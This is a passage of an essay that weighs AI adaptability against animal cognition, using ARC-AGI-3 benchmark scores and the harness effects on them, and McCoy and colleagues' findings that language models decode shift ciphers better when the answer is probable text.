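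The fastest change has come in ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules, the goal and a way to reach it. This resembles what the cognitive buffer hypothesis asks of an animal in a new place, without the danger. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people without any preparation solved all 135 games. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

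score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The score is capped at 100 per cent, and the human baseline is the second-best of ten first-time players, so an average person would score below 100 per cent. A model that takes twice as many actions as that player scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. A low score can therefore mean either that the model failed or that it succeeded slowly.

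When the test appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37 per cent, which ARC Prize later revised to 0.50 per cent. By July, Claude Opus 5 held the record at 30.2 per cent, and on 3 September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A model would get that score if it solved every level but took about 26 per cent more actions on each than the human standard.

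These figures come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which manages the model's memory in ways that OpenAI designed. The harness also mattered for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8 per cent officially and 38.3 per cent in a setup that kept its earlier reasoning between moves, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI describes the gain as threefold, but these two figures differ almost fivefold, so they may not cover the same games. Even so, the test conditions evidently caused some of the early failures, as Macphail suspected of many failures by animals.

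It is less certain that the gains reflect a general ability to adapt. The test's format became public in March, so developers could train later models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on the same genre of puzzle, although his test cannot show what Anthropic did. ARC Prize instead attributes the gains to better reasoning.

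Either explanation weakens the argument from missing pressures. If the gain came from practice on puzzle games, training had included the problem of coping with new surroundings, at least within one genre. If it came from general reasoning, a process other than the animal pressures was enough to produce the ability. Defenders of the argument can still say that the ability is narrower than an animal's, and new kinds of game would test that claim better than higher scores on this one.

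### Errors that reflect the training task

Another approach is to ask what an AI's actual training should make it good and bad at, rather than which pressures it lacks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) do this in *Embers of Autoregression*, using an analogy from biology. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year, remember places better than scrub jays, which depend less on stored food. Language models are trained mainly to predict internet text, so McCoy's team reasoned that they should do best when the task and the answer are common in such text, even if probability is irrelevant to the problem.

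They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 11 simple tasks. One was to decode a message in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places through the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. It also did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, which is less than a hundredth as common online. In one example with a shift of 12, it wrongly decoded a sentence about something not planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

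Bayes' rule suggests how such errors can arise:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose a model decodes imperfectly, so that the coded letters favour the right sentence over a wrong one by only 5 to 1. If the wrong sentence is 20 times as common in ordinary text, the combined odds favour the wrong sentence by 4 to 1. How common a sentence was would not affect the output of a program that just moved each letter back.

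Reasoning models should be less prone to these errors, because their training also rewards correct answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It did much better than older models on rare versions of tasks, and on the original five tasks its scores for common and rare versions were similar. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. On a harder sorting task, it did worse at reverse alphabetical order than at alphabetical order. It also used more steps to decode the rare cipher than the common one, even when its accuracy on the two was nearly the same.

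Later work shows some signs of the same weakness. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that better instructions helped language models most with less common shifts, and also improved the cipher results of weaker reasoning models such as o3-mini at low effort. Neither that work nor the study of o1 covers the strongest models of 2026, so the effect may since have shrunk or disappeared on tasks this simple.

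Like the argument from missing pressures, McCoy's approach holds that a system's history shapes its abilities, but unlike that argument, it predicts uneven performance. A model should do well where training has often required an ability and poorly on rare versions of the same task. Opus 5's results on Ning's puzzles fit that pattern. Uneven performance does not show that a model lacks the ability altogether, since animals such as the food-storing chickadees also do best at the problems they usually face.
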